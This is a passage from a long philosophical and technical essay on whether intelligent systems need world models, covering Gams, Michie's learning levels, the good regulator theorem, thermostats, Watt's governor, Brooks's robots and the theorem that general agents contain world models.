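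This objection is good against the general claim but weaker against the reply about primality. Anyone who describes a model must choose a level of detail. Gupta and Pruthi themselves note that a model of a board game tracks the squares rather than the grain of the wood, and nobody thinks the squares are arbitrary. Primality is just as well defined, and researchers could use the methods of Li and colleagues to test whether a particular system represents it and relies on it. They could therefore refute the claim that the system represents primality, even if they could not refute the claim that all understanding consists of some model or other.

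The domino example does show that "has a world model" is too lax a criterion for understanding, since the tracker has an extremely accurate model and would pass. A better criterion would have to specify which states matter, and performance in new cases can help identify them. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other calculates *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer the table, while someone who cares about internal structure will prefer the formula. But if the test includes a time that isn't in the table, only the formula gives an answer. Primality is useful in the same way, since it applies to numbers and machines that the tracker has never simulated.

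### Several models at once

Matjaž Gams, a computer scientist at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, thought that no system with a single model could be intelligent. In *Strong vs. Weak AI* (Gams, 1995), he also gave Searle's terms new meanings. He used "strong AI" for the view that pure algorithms can produce intelligence regardless of the technology or architecture. His "weak AI" rejects this view and draws on biology, cognitive science and other fields. Gams supported weak AI in this sense, and someone who holds that position can still expect people to build intelligent machines one day.

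The general version of Gams's principle of multiple knowledge is that in real-life problems it is usually better to combine several models that represent the problem differently than to rely on one, if there is a reasonable way to combine them. The strong version is that multiple models are a necessary part of intelligence in any machine or living being, though Gams did not claim that they are sufficient.

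The general version rests on the fact that every model imposes its own structure on the data, including the noise, and we rarely know beforehand which structure will suit new cases. Suppose three models are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their errors independently. A majority vote among them is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 per cent. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

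Gams cited results from learning theory in which a combined system does at least as well as its best member, and his own measurements and simulations. He calculated that the method of combination needs a success rate of only around 60 per cent, slightly better than chance, to bring an improvement. He relied more on analogies for the strong version. He said that groups of experts outperform single experts, and that research on the divided brain suggests human thought has many parts. He also mentioned the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics as a possible theoretical background.

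The evidence about performance is persuasive, and engineers routinely combine models for this reason, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires several models. Gams concedes that several models can always be merged into one that performs equally well, and in his own experiments merging them made the system simpler and more accurate. He denies only that a learner could generally arrive at the single model without first building several. His principle is about how a system develops, so we can't apply it by inspecting the finished system. It is also unclear how to count models. A neural network is one model if we count programs and perhaps thousands if we count the regularities it has learned. Unless Gams specifies how to count, his strong thesis is as hard to refute as the claim that Gupta and Pruthi criticise.

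Critics also told Gams that his principle conflicts with the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Adding tapes to a Turing machine doesn't let it compute anything more. In *Weak Intelligence*, Gams replies that the essential difference lies in programs that interact with one another, and he thinks an open environment makes them stronger still. A system that receives information from outside can solve problems that a sealed system can't, such as finding out that someone has repaired the lock. But a single program can receive information too, so this argument supports adding more input rather than more models.

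Keeping several models has a clearer advantage in the hospital drug case. Averaging the two models' predictions for giving everyone the drug, 80 and 50 per cent, gives 65 per cent, which is wrong whichever model is true. Keeping the models separate shows the hospital that it needs an experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that machines that do research should normally maintain several models and can choose experiments that expose the differences between them. His robot Adam, which studied yeast genetics, chose experiments to decide between competing hypotheses written in logic.

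### Reasoning with known rules

Someone can solve a sudoku without experiments or outside information. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, where they argue against including world models in the definition of reasoning. They define reasoning as a search for a connection between ideas, in which each step and the decision to stop depend on what earlier steps have found. Mathematics, formal logic and puzzles are closed worlds with explicit rules, so a system can search them without learning how its physical surroundings work. The researchers accept that robots often need a world model to perform well, but they think that requiring one for reasoning confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs.

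Nwadike and colleagues are right that reasoning doesn't require a model of the physical world, but a sudoku solver still has a model in the broader sense. It records the current grid and can predict what the grid will look like after it writes in a digit. Their formal definition of reasoning also includes states and transitions between them. Like a conventional chess engine, the solver was given its rules and didn't have to discover them. Their argument therefore shows that a system can reason without seeking a model, but not that it can reason without having one.

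One of their own examples also fits poorly with the idea of a closed world. In a question from a reasoning test, a report claims that a special programme for children aged three to five improves their chances at school, and concludes that all children should have it. The test-taker must find the flaw. The correct answer is that many of the children had already received other education without the investigators' knowledge. Recognising this as a flaw requires knowing that earlier education could explain the children's success. This is the same kind of causal knowledge about the world that separates the two models of the drug.

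Reasoning is not enough to make a system strong in List's sense, even in a closed world, since a sudoku program only reasons and is not strong. A critic of world models would need a separate argument that a system could have broad abilities without one.

### Michie's three levels

Nwadike and colleagues do ask for something besides correct answers. They want systems to write out their intermediate steps so that people can check them, because a system may get the right answer from memory or by a shortcut. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, had already made explanation part of a classification of machine learning in 1988. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, describe his three levels:

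| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| weak | improves its performance with data |
| strong | also states what it has learned in symbols that people can interpret |
| ultra-strong | also teaches people, so that they do better on new cases than people who learn by themselves |

A weak learner would get better at predicting which dominoes fall. A strong learner would also state a rule about factors, and an ultra-strong learner would explain the rule well enough for a person to use it to make predictions about new numbers.

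The ultra-strong level is much easier to measure than Poincaré's demand. To test for it, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. One studies examples, and the other studies the machine's explanations. Both then work on new cases without further help. The effect of the explanations is the second group's average score minus the first's, and the system qualifies only if this difference is positive and unlikely to be due to chance. The difference can also be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found in experiments with simple two-player games that people given explanations outside a certain "cognitive window" did worse than people who learned unaided.

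Even the strong level would be too demanding as a criterion for intelligence. No animal can write down what it has learned, and most people can't explain how they keep a bicycle upright. According to Gams, Michie used the word "subarticulacy" for people's inability to put much of what they do into words. He thought that a suitably programmed machine could explain thought processes that people could not, and that this ability would help reveal it as a machine in Turing's test.

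### What fluent explanations show

Researchers first demonstrated ultra-strong learning with systems whose learned rules were logic programs. People can read these programs, and the computer runs them to get its answers, so the stated rule is the one the machine uses. A language model's explanation is more text the model produces, and it may have little to do with how the model computed the answer.

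Nwadike and colleagues therefore ask both whether an explanation's steps are correct and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the information the model relied on. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. In some experiments, answers often stayed the same when researchers shortened the stated reasoning or put errors into it. Later work suggests that some tests were too strict because they required the model to mention everything that influenced it. Michie's strong level has become too lax if any fluent explanation counts as stating what a system has learned. Requiring faithfulness too would bring it closer to what it meant for logic programs.

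A language model's fluency doesn't guarantee that it can teach, either. Ai and colleagues gave people a circuit with one faulty part and asked which test to do first. The best test splits the possible faults most evenly. A separate learning program had found this strategy, and language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned its rules into plain English. Language models acting as judges rated explanations produced this way above handwritten templates that had successfully taught people other tasks in earlier experiments.

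The results for the 144 people in the analysis were less encouraging. The 40 who learned by themselves, the 62 who received the language models' explanations and the 42 who received short ones written by experts did not differ significantly, either on circuits or on two similar tasks, finding a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list. Among the 56 people who had done better at the start, only the experts' explanations helped with the circuits. This last finding comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups, and the language models date from early 2025, so newer ones may well teach people better. The trial does show that a language model's high rating of an explanation is poor evidence that people will learn from it.

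A system's success at teaching would not prove much if the lesson came from a textbook, since a printed book can also raise its readers' scores without having learned anything. If a language model teaches someone Euclid's proof, the credit may belong to the people who wrote its training texts. The ultra-strong level is therefore also too lax for systems trained on human explanations, unless they teach something they worked out from data themselves.

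The same caution applies to the domino. A language model could answer "because 641 is prime" just because its training data included Hofstadter's book or a discussion of it. It would be more informative to describe the network without saying what it is for, leave out the test for 23, and ask what happens when the input is 529.

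## Thermostats, steam governors and robots without maps

Thermostats and similar machines are a good test of criteria about models because anyone can open the case and find out why the machine acted as it did. A criterion that credits a thermostat with a model of the world is too lax to pick out strong systems. A criterion could also be too demanding, because some robots in the 1980s moved around busy offices without any map of them.

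### The good regulator theorem

Engineers often start by building a model of whatever they want to control, though they used to regard this as one option among several. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a model was necessary. They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings if it is to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently.

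In their setup, a system is in some state, a regulator gives a response, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it keeps the outcome as constant as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by the entropy of the outcome,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), summed over the possible outcomes *z*

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out.

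Suppose the state is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance, the response is also 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is their sum modulo 3, which means the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. The regulator has to hold the outcome at zero:

| State | Response | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If the regulator tosses a coin in state 1 to choose between 2 and 0, the outcome is 1 in one case out of six and 0 in the rest, and the entropy rises from zero to about 0.65 bits. The core of the proof is that moving probability from a less common outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that lets the outcome vary within a single state can't be the best.

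Tossing a coin does no harm when both responses lead to the same outcome. If the regulator could also respond with 5, for instance, the effect would be the same as with 2. Conant and Ashby call such variation unnecessarily complex and restrict the theorem to the simplest of the best regulators, which give exactly one response to each state. The response is then a function of the state, and this is all they mean by calling the regulator a model. "Every" in their title is therefore an exaggeration, as they admit in their discussion.

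The three responses in the table are all different, so an observer could work out the state from the response. But if the regulator also had a button that set the outcome to zero whatever the state, it could regulate perfectly by always pressing it, and that constant response would still be a function of the state. The LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* considers such a regulator and concludes that little about models follows from the theorem. "Good" is also a weak standard here, because always holding the outcome at 2 would give the same entropy. The post cites Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit.

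Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" was hard to define. They considered examples ranging from a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that gets only the connections right, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They even remarked that it might seem possible to make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. Their own definition is open to this complaint, because the table above doesn't show how one state leads to another and so can't be used to predict what the system will do next.

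### Two repairs

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the original paper on the theorem may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a piece of mathematics. For example, if the outcome were the regulator's response minus the system's state, the regulator could hold the outcome at zero by copying the state, and the copy would count as a model. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so the regulator does not have to infer it. Another critic, in *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, finds the main theorem correct but trivial.

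Wentworth first supposes that the regulator sees only evidence about the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state given the evidence and based its response only on those probabilities. But this describes only its behaviour, and the regulator might look up its responses in a list without calculating any probabilities.

Wentworth adds a delay to reach a conclusion about the inside of the regulator. Suppose a regulator reads a dial with nine positions in the morning, numbered 0 to 8, and the system's state is the remainder after dividing the position by 3. In the evening, the regulator has to answer a question printed on a card. If the question is always whether the state is 0, the regulator need only store a yes or a no. If the question is sometimes whether the state is 1 instead, the regulator has to store which of the three states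 it was. It never needs the dial position itself, so if storage must be kept to a minimum, the best regulator stores only the state.

When the dial gives only partial evidence, the best regulator must store the probability of each state in some form. This holds if the cards are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different responses to at least one card. Wentworth's conditions for needing a model are that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, receives information in more than one batch, stores as little as possible, and can face many different tasks depending on later information.

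This is a much better theorem, but the condition about storage limits its use. The ten-entry list that opened the lock in the first section worked even though it stored more than it needed to, and brains and trained networks may do the same. The theorem also requires a record of only the system's probable state, which a regulator could keep without having anything that corresponds to the rest of the lock's table.

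In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) wanted a theorem that covered every successful regulator. They had to explain the many simple simulated creatures and robots, built by Artificial Life researchers, that do their tasks with no apparent model.

If an agent keeps itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs. The belief for each state is a list of all the conditions of the surroundings that may accompany that state while everything stays within those limits. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. After each action and each sensor reading, the new list includes every condition that a reasoner who started from the old list, and knew how the surroundings worked, could not rule out. The list may also include conditions that this reasoner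 could rule out, because the agent may forget things.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its list contains all the acceptable conditions of a propped door and never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this result and call the doorstop's model trivial, in contrast to that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should start by building a model, because knowing that every regulator has a model, perhaps a trivial one, gives a designer no reason to build one first. They also say that the model depends partly on the observer, as Searle said of computation, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

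Virgo and colleagues have removed the restrictive assumptions, but every system that works now counts as having a model. A criterion for strong AI would have to specify how far from trivial a model must be, which they leave open.

### Three beliefs and a goal

John McCarthy, who with Patrick Hayes had defined intelligence in 1969 as requiring a model of the world, was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

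McCarthy allowed a simple thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, but he found it useful for thinking through a fault when the upstairs of his house became too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck.

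Searle quoted McCarthy's claim in 1980 and asked his readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat, "that hunk of metal on the wall", to have real beliefs. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. Searle argued that if the thermostat has them too, then the mind is everywhere, and strong AI cannot explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

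In a draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that he had credited every machine with beliefs. He held that telephones and light switches have none, because ascribing beliefs to them is not the best way to express what anyone knows about them. But he thought a parent could sensibly tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count sets with at most one member, but leaving out 0 and 1 would make the number system worse.

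That is a fair answer to the charge that mind would be everywhere. But it doesn't help to separate strong systems from weak ones, because whether it is useful to ascribe thoughts to a machine depends partly on who is describing it. The child needs to talk about what the thermostat thinks, while the engineer who designed it does not. Searle was asking about something that doesn't depend on who is describing the machine.

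The thermostat also falls short of stricter standards. Its belief that the room is too cold repeats what its sensor measures at that moment, so Li and colleagues would say that the fact was already in the input. It also has no record of what happens when the heating comes on. It has to wait until the room is cold before it acts. Conant and Ashby called this a primitive form of regulation because it can only correct errors that have already occurred. They contrasted it with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

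### The arms of the steam governor

The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in 1788 has been a favourite example in this debate since 1995, when the philosopher Tim van Gelder used it to argue that cognition might not need representations. Its vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

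Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with a device a programmer might design, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. Each step would work on a symbol for the speed. Watt's governor has no such steps, and van Gelder thought nothing in it represents anything.

William Bechtel disagreed in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). In his view, the angle of the arms represents the speed of the flywheel, because the valve needs information about the speed in a form that can move it, and the arms supply this. The physics supports him as long as the speed is steady. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, *l* is the arm's length, Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, then the arms settle where

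cos θ = *g* / (*l*Ω²)

If a steam governor's arms are half a metre long, they swing out to about 44 degrees from vertical at 50 turns a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns. An engineer who could see only the arms could work out the speed from their angle.

But when the load on the engine suddenly changes, the arms lag behind and may swing too far, so they can be at the same angle at different speeds. Van Gelder also stressed that the engine's speed moves the arms while, at the same time, the arms change the speed through the valve. He thought a pair of linked equations described this better than saying that one stands for the other.

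The lag doesn't refute Bechtel, since a thermometer lags too and still indicates the temperature. Van Gelder's other point has more force, because the equations explain the governor's behaviour completely, and calling the angle a representation adds little to them. Bechtel says one function of representations is to stand in for things outside a system, so that the system can operate on them without needing the world. The arms do this poorly. They drop if the flywheel stops, and they can't be used to work out what a faster engine would do. If Bechtel is nevertheless right that the angle represents the speed, then even an eighteenth-century governor has a representation, and having one is far too lax a criterion for strength.

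### What would make it a map?

Philosophers have tried to say what a representation must do beyond responding to its cause. William Ramsey argued in 2007 that a mere detector only passes a signal along, and that calling it a representation explains nothing. A map does more. Paweł Gładziejewski later set out four conditions for a map-like representation, which the woman who crosses her dark kitchen can illustrate:

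1. It has a structure like that of the thing it represents. The table lies between the door and the fridge on her mental map, as it does in the kitchen.
2. It guides what she does, and it does so successfully because of that likeness.
3. She can use it when the thing is absent, for example to plan a new layout from her office.
4. It can be wrong, and she can discover this, perhaps by walking into the table.

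Simple machines do better on this list than one might expect:

| | Likeness | Guides action | Works in the thing's absence | Can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metal strip in a thermostat | bends further as it gets warmer | yes | no | yes, near a candle |
| arms of the governor | rise as the engine speeds up | yes | no | yes, while the speed is changing |
| digit that tracks the lock | flips when the lock flips | yes | yes, since the lock's state is out of sight | yes, if someone flips it by hand |

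Dry ice held next to the sensor has the opposite effect from the candle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thermostat represents the room as colder than it is and turns on the furnace.

Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that there is no difference between detectors and structural representations once we spell out what each is. The likeness condition is easy to meet because any detector with several states can match the order of the things it detects, as the metal strip does. Morgan added that structural representations occur even in plants. A plant's daily clock, for example, keeps running for some time in constant darkness, so it meets the condition about absence too. Marco Facchin argued in 2021 that some detectors satisfy all of Gładziejewski's conditions.

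Defenders of the conditions reply that a real map works because it resembles the world, so a more accurate map leads to fewer collisions. But a thermostat also keeps the room steadier if its strip tracks the temperature more accurately. The difference seems better treated as one of degree. The kitchen map has many parts that its user can combine for new purposes, while the strip tracks only temperature and has one use.

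The most instructive case is the digit that tracks the lock, which meets every condition in the table even though it is a single binary digit in a system that can only open a door. The system lacks the second half of the fourth condition, the ability to discover that its record is wrong, as its behavior after the lock's repair showed. Requiring this ability would go beyond requiring that a system have and use a map, and would come close to requiring that it seek one.

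### Robots that look again

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought his colleagues relied too much on internal models and planning. A typical robot of the time built a model of the room from its camera images, used the model to find a plan and then carried out the plan. This was slow, and if somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date. From the mid-1980s, Brooks instead built robots with layered control systems. Each layer connected sensors to motors by a short route, and all the layers ran at once.

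His first such robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors. The bottom layer made it move away from anything that came close. With only this layer, it would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached. A second layer gave it a new random direction every ten seconds or so, while the bottom layer still prevented collisions. A third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, overriding the random directions. Brooks could test each layer before he added the next, and if a higher layer failed, the lower ones went on working.

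Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built Herbert, a robot that wandered through the laboratory's offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. No part of it stored a plan for the whole task. One set of circuits found a can with a laser and drove the robot until the can was in front of it. The arm began to reach when its own circuits detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the first set. The hand closed when something came between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert grasped it without any special instruction, because the situation in the world triggered the next step.

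Brooks summed up his approach in 1990 as "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot needs only to sense the right things often enough. People also rely on looking again instead of remembering. In 1990s experiments, Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks. Most looked at the pattern once to choose a block and again to see where it went, although they could easily have remembered both. A criterion requiring an intelligent system to keep an internal record of everything it needs would therefore exclude people doing ordinary tasks.

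The robots are weaker evidence that a criterion is too demanding. Herbert could cope with real offices, which a chess engine cannot do, but collecting cans doesn't make it clearly intelligent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such work aims for coordinated low-level abilities in the unrestricted real world, and Brooks spoke of insect-level intelligence.

Insects may also depend on more than what they sense at the moment. After foraging, a desert ant runs straight back to its nest. If an experimenter moves the ant before it sets off for home, it runs in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken it home from the original spot, then starts to search. The ant has kept a record of where its unseen nest lies, and moving the ant makes that record wrong.

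### What looking again cannot provide

In "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991), a reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. But he thought such activity could do without representation only where the surroundings supply enough cues at the moment of action and no action that seems good at the time leads to a trap later.

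Many human tasks don't meet these conditions. Taking precautions against a future danger means responding to something no sensor can detect yet, and dealing with other people requires anticipating what they will do. Kirsh also mentioned following a new recipe and working out how many sheets of paper are needed to wrap a parcel. One could find out by cutting the paper, but that uses it up.

The lock is the simplest example of the difficulty, because a robot could sense the door a thousand times a second without finding out whether it was locked. A follower of Brooks could answer that the robot should use the world as its memory, for instance by turning over a card at every press. That would work, and people do the same with notes and shopping lists. But the card records a hidden state just as the digit does, only outside the machine.

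Brooks's position was more moderate than his slogan suggests. He opposed using a detailed central model as the basis for most of an intelligent system, but he did not claim that his robots had no internal states. Allen's third layer had to track how far the robot had travelled towards the place it had picked, because avoiding obstacles kept pushing it off course. Brooks allowed that someone might call the numbers passing between the circuits implicit representations, although he saw no point in doing so. He also left it to experiments to show how far the approach could go.

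By 1990 Brooks's own laboratory had a robot with a map, Maja Matarić's Toto. Toto recognised walls and corridors as it explored, and assigned each landmark its own small unit, linked to the units for neighbouring landmarks. When Toto had to return to a landmark, a signal spread through the links from that landmark's unit, and the unit for Toto's current position used it to choose a direction. No central planner consulted the map, so Brooks could regard Toto as an extension of his method, though Kirsh could point out that the robot was now heading for a place it could not see.

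Brooks later co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner appeared in 2002. The first Roombas had no map. They cleaned by spiralling, following walls and bouncing off furniture in new directions, and they covered most of a floor by going over parts of it several times. In 2015 the company began selling a model that used a camera to build a map, so it could return to its charger and later resume where it had left off. Even with the map, it is still a weak system in List's sense, because it can only clean floors.

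## An agent whose choices reveal a model

The first Roombas could do without a map partly because they had only one job. A robot that takes orders, such as "fetch the keys from the study, or the spare set from the kitchen if the study is locked", must do well at jobs it has never been given before. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that any agent that is good at enough such jobs makes choices that contain the information needed to predict its environment. They present the result as an answer to Brooks, who, as they read him, held that all intelligent behaviour could emerge without an internal model. The paper appeared in conference proceedings under a firmer title, *General agents need world models* (2025).

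### Goals with several steps

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what follows each action never change.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or at some later time. Richens and colleagues join these goals into sequences and let the agent choose among several of them. In their example, a maintenance robot can repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The right choice depends on how likely each course is to succeed, so if the repair is difficult, looking for the engineer is better. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

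The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth *n* if its chance of reaching each of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.2 and a perfect agent would reach a goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 40 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who knows only which actions the agent would take for each goal can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

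|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit on the error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals. The method works regardless of how the agent was designed or trained, and it requires no access to the agent's internal workings.

### Ten tries at a worn lock

Suppose the button from the first section has worn out, so a press flips the lock only with probability 0.7. A window now shows whether the lock is open, so nothing is hidden. A researcher wants to find out how often a press opens the shut lock, but she can only set goals for the agent and watch what it does.

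She sets goals that involve ten tries from the shut position. Between tries, the agent can press as many times as it needs to shut the lock again. It can pursue either "the lock opens on at most *k* of the ten tries" or "it opens on more than *k*". It must begin with a pause to pursue the first goal, or with a push at the door to pursue the second. Nothing it does after this first move can improve its odds.

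| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

As the researcher raises *k*, a perfect agent first prefers "at most *k*" at *k* = 7. She divides 7 by the ten tries and gets 0.7. For long goals and small failure rates, Richens and colleagues subtract a half from *k* before dividing, which would give 0.65 here. Her estimate is exact partly by luck, because any chance between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. With a hundred tries, the switch would come at 70, and the range would narrow to about 0.694 to 0.704.

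An agent with a failure rate of one half could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. But longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. Each try has two sub-goals and the opening move adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21 and a thousand tries make a goal of depth 2,001. By the formula above, even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible at goals of depth 2,001 must reveal the chance to within 0.05. It can't bet on at most 600 openings in a thousand, for instance, because that almost never happens.

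An agent that wrongly assumed the chance was one half would switch at *k* = 5 and choose a goal with a 15 per cent chance of success over one with an 85 per cent chance. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues add that if an agent chooses well by the standard of its own model, the same questions recover that model, whether or not it is true. This version assumes that the agent has a model.

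The argument fails if every goal concerns only the next step. A perfect agent whose goal is to open the lock in one move presses the button, even if a press works only one time in a hundred, because pausing never opens the lock. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals put no limits on any of the probabilities. Their proof considers a world in which all actions have the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

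### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and gave them goals of depth 10 to 600. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

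| Steps in the training record | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 100 | Error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

However much they were trained, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Doing well on average was still enough for the procedure to work in this small world, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

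But these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the probabilities from its training record and planned with them, although the extraction procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent is known to have, but it provides no evidence that a model-free learner would have one. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. A record of 10,000 random steps contains about 100 observations of each combination of state and action, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

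### General, in one world

Richens and colleagues say they prove that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model, for instance to plan. As with the 2024 theorem about causal models, a huge list of the right moves for every goal would reveal the 0.7 just as well.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to seek a model either, since a programmer could have supplied the 0.7. Richens and colleagues come closest to saying that an agent must seek one when they discuss strong AI, in the sense of AI with broad ability. They argue that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to keep learning as it acts.

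"General" in the title means good at many goals in one world. A short program that contains the lock's table, the number 0.7 and the formula for the odds would do as well as possible at every goal in the lock's world. The theorem's definition makes this program a general agent, but it is a weak system in List's sense because it can only work a lock. This kind of generality is therefore too lax as a criterion for strength. It is also too demanding if the goals are long. Someone who had used the worn lock for years would probably have to guess whether it was more likely than not to open more than 66 times in a hundred tries, and we wouldn't call her unintelligent for that.

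Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This follows from the theorem if it means that a general agent must have the information in a model. But the theorem still allows a model-free method to produce an agent whose choices encode a model, as Richens and colleagues accept. Their practical point is that designers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a model by choosing a model-free method.

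They also hope that extracted models could help people check the plans of capable agents in domains that people understand poorly. This would require much better procedures. Even the world with 20 states has 2,000 probabilities to recover (20 states × 5 actions × 20 possible next states), and each takes several questions. Chess has far too many states for this method.

### Random choices, hidden states and uneven ability

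*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. Their failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin to choose between the researcher's two goals would do at least half as well as possible, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, where the agent only chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the worn lock, a perfect agent prefers three openings in a row (0.34) to a single failure (0.30), but it prefers the single failure to four openings in a row (0.24). It also prefers 33 openings in a row to ten failures in a row, but not 34. From the last two choices, the researcher can tell that the chance of the lock opening is between about 0.697 and 0.701. But each of these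 long runs has a chance of less than one in 100,000, and it is hard to see how an agent would learn from experience which is more likely.

Cifuentes extends the result to hidden states. He proves that if someone covers the window, so that the agent can no longer see whether the lock is open, but the agent is still as good as possible at the same goals, its choices still reveal the probability. He explains that this is less remarkable than it sounds, because the goals refer to the real state of the lock, so the agent may reach one without knowing it. There is no deadline, so after the opening move the agent can do no better than act at random, and it has to know only which result is more likely. If goals instead refer to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, a perfect agent needs to know nothing about the probabilities.

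In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav study worlds that return to a starting point, so a researcher can recreate a history and question the agent about it repeatedly. Under that assumption, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Such a model need not include a bolt in the case of the original silent lock.

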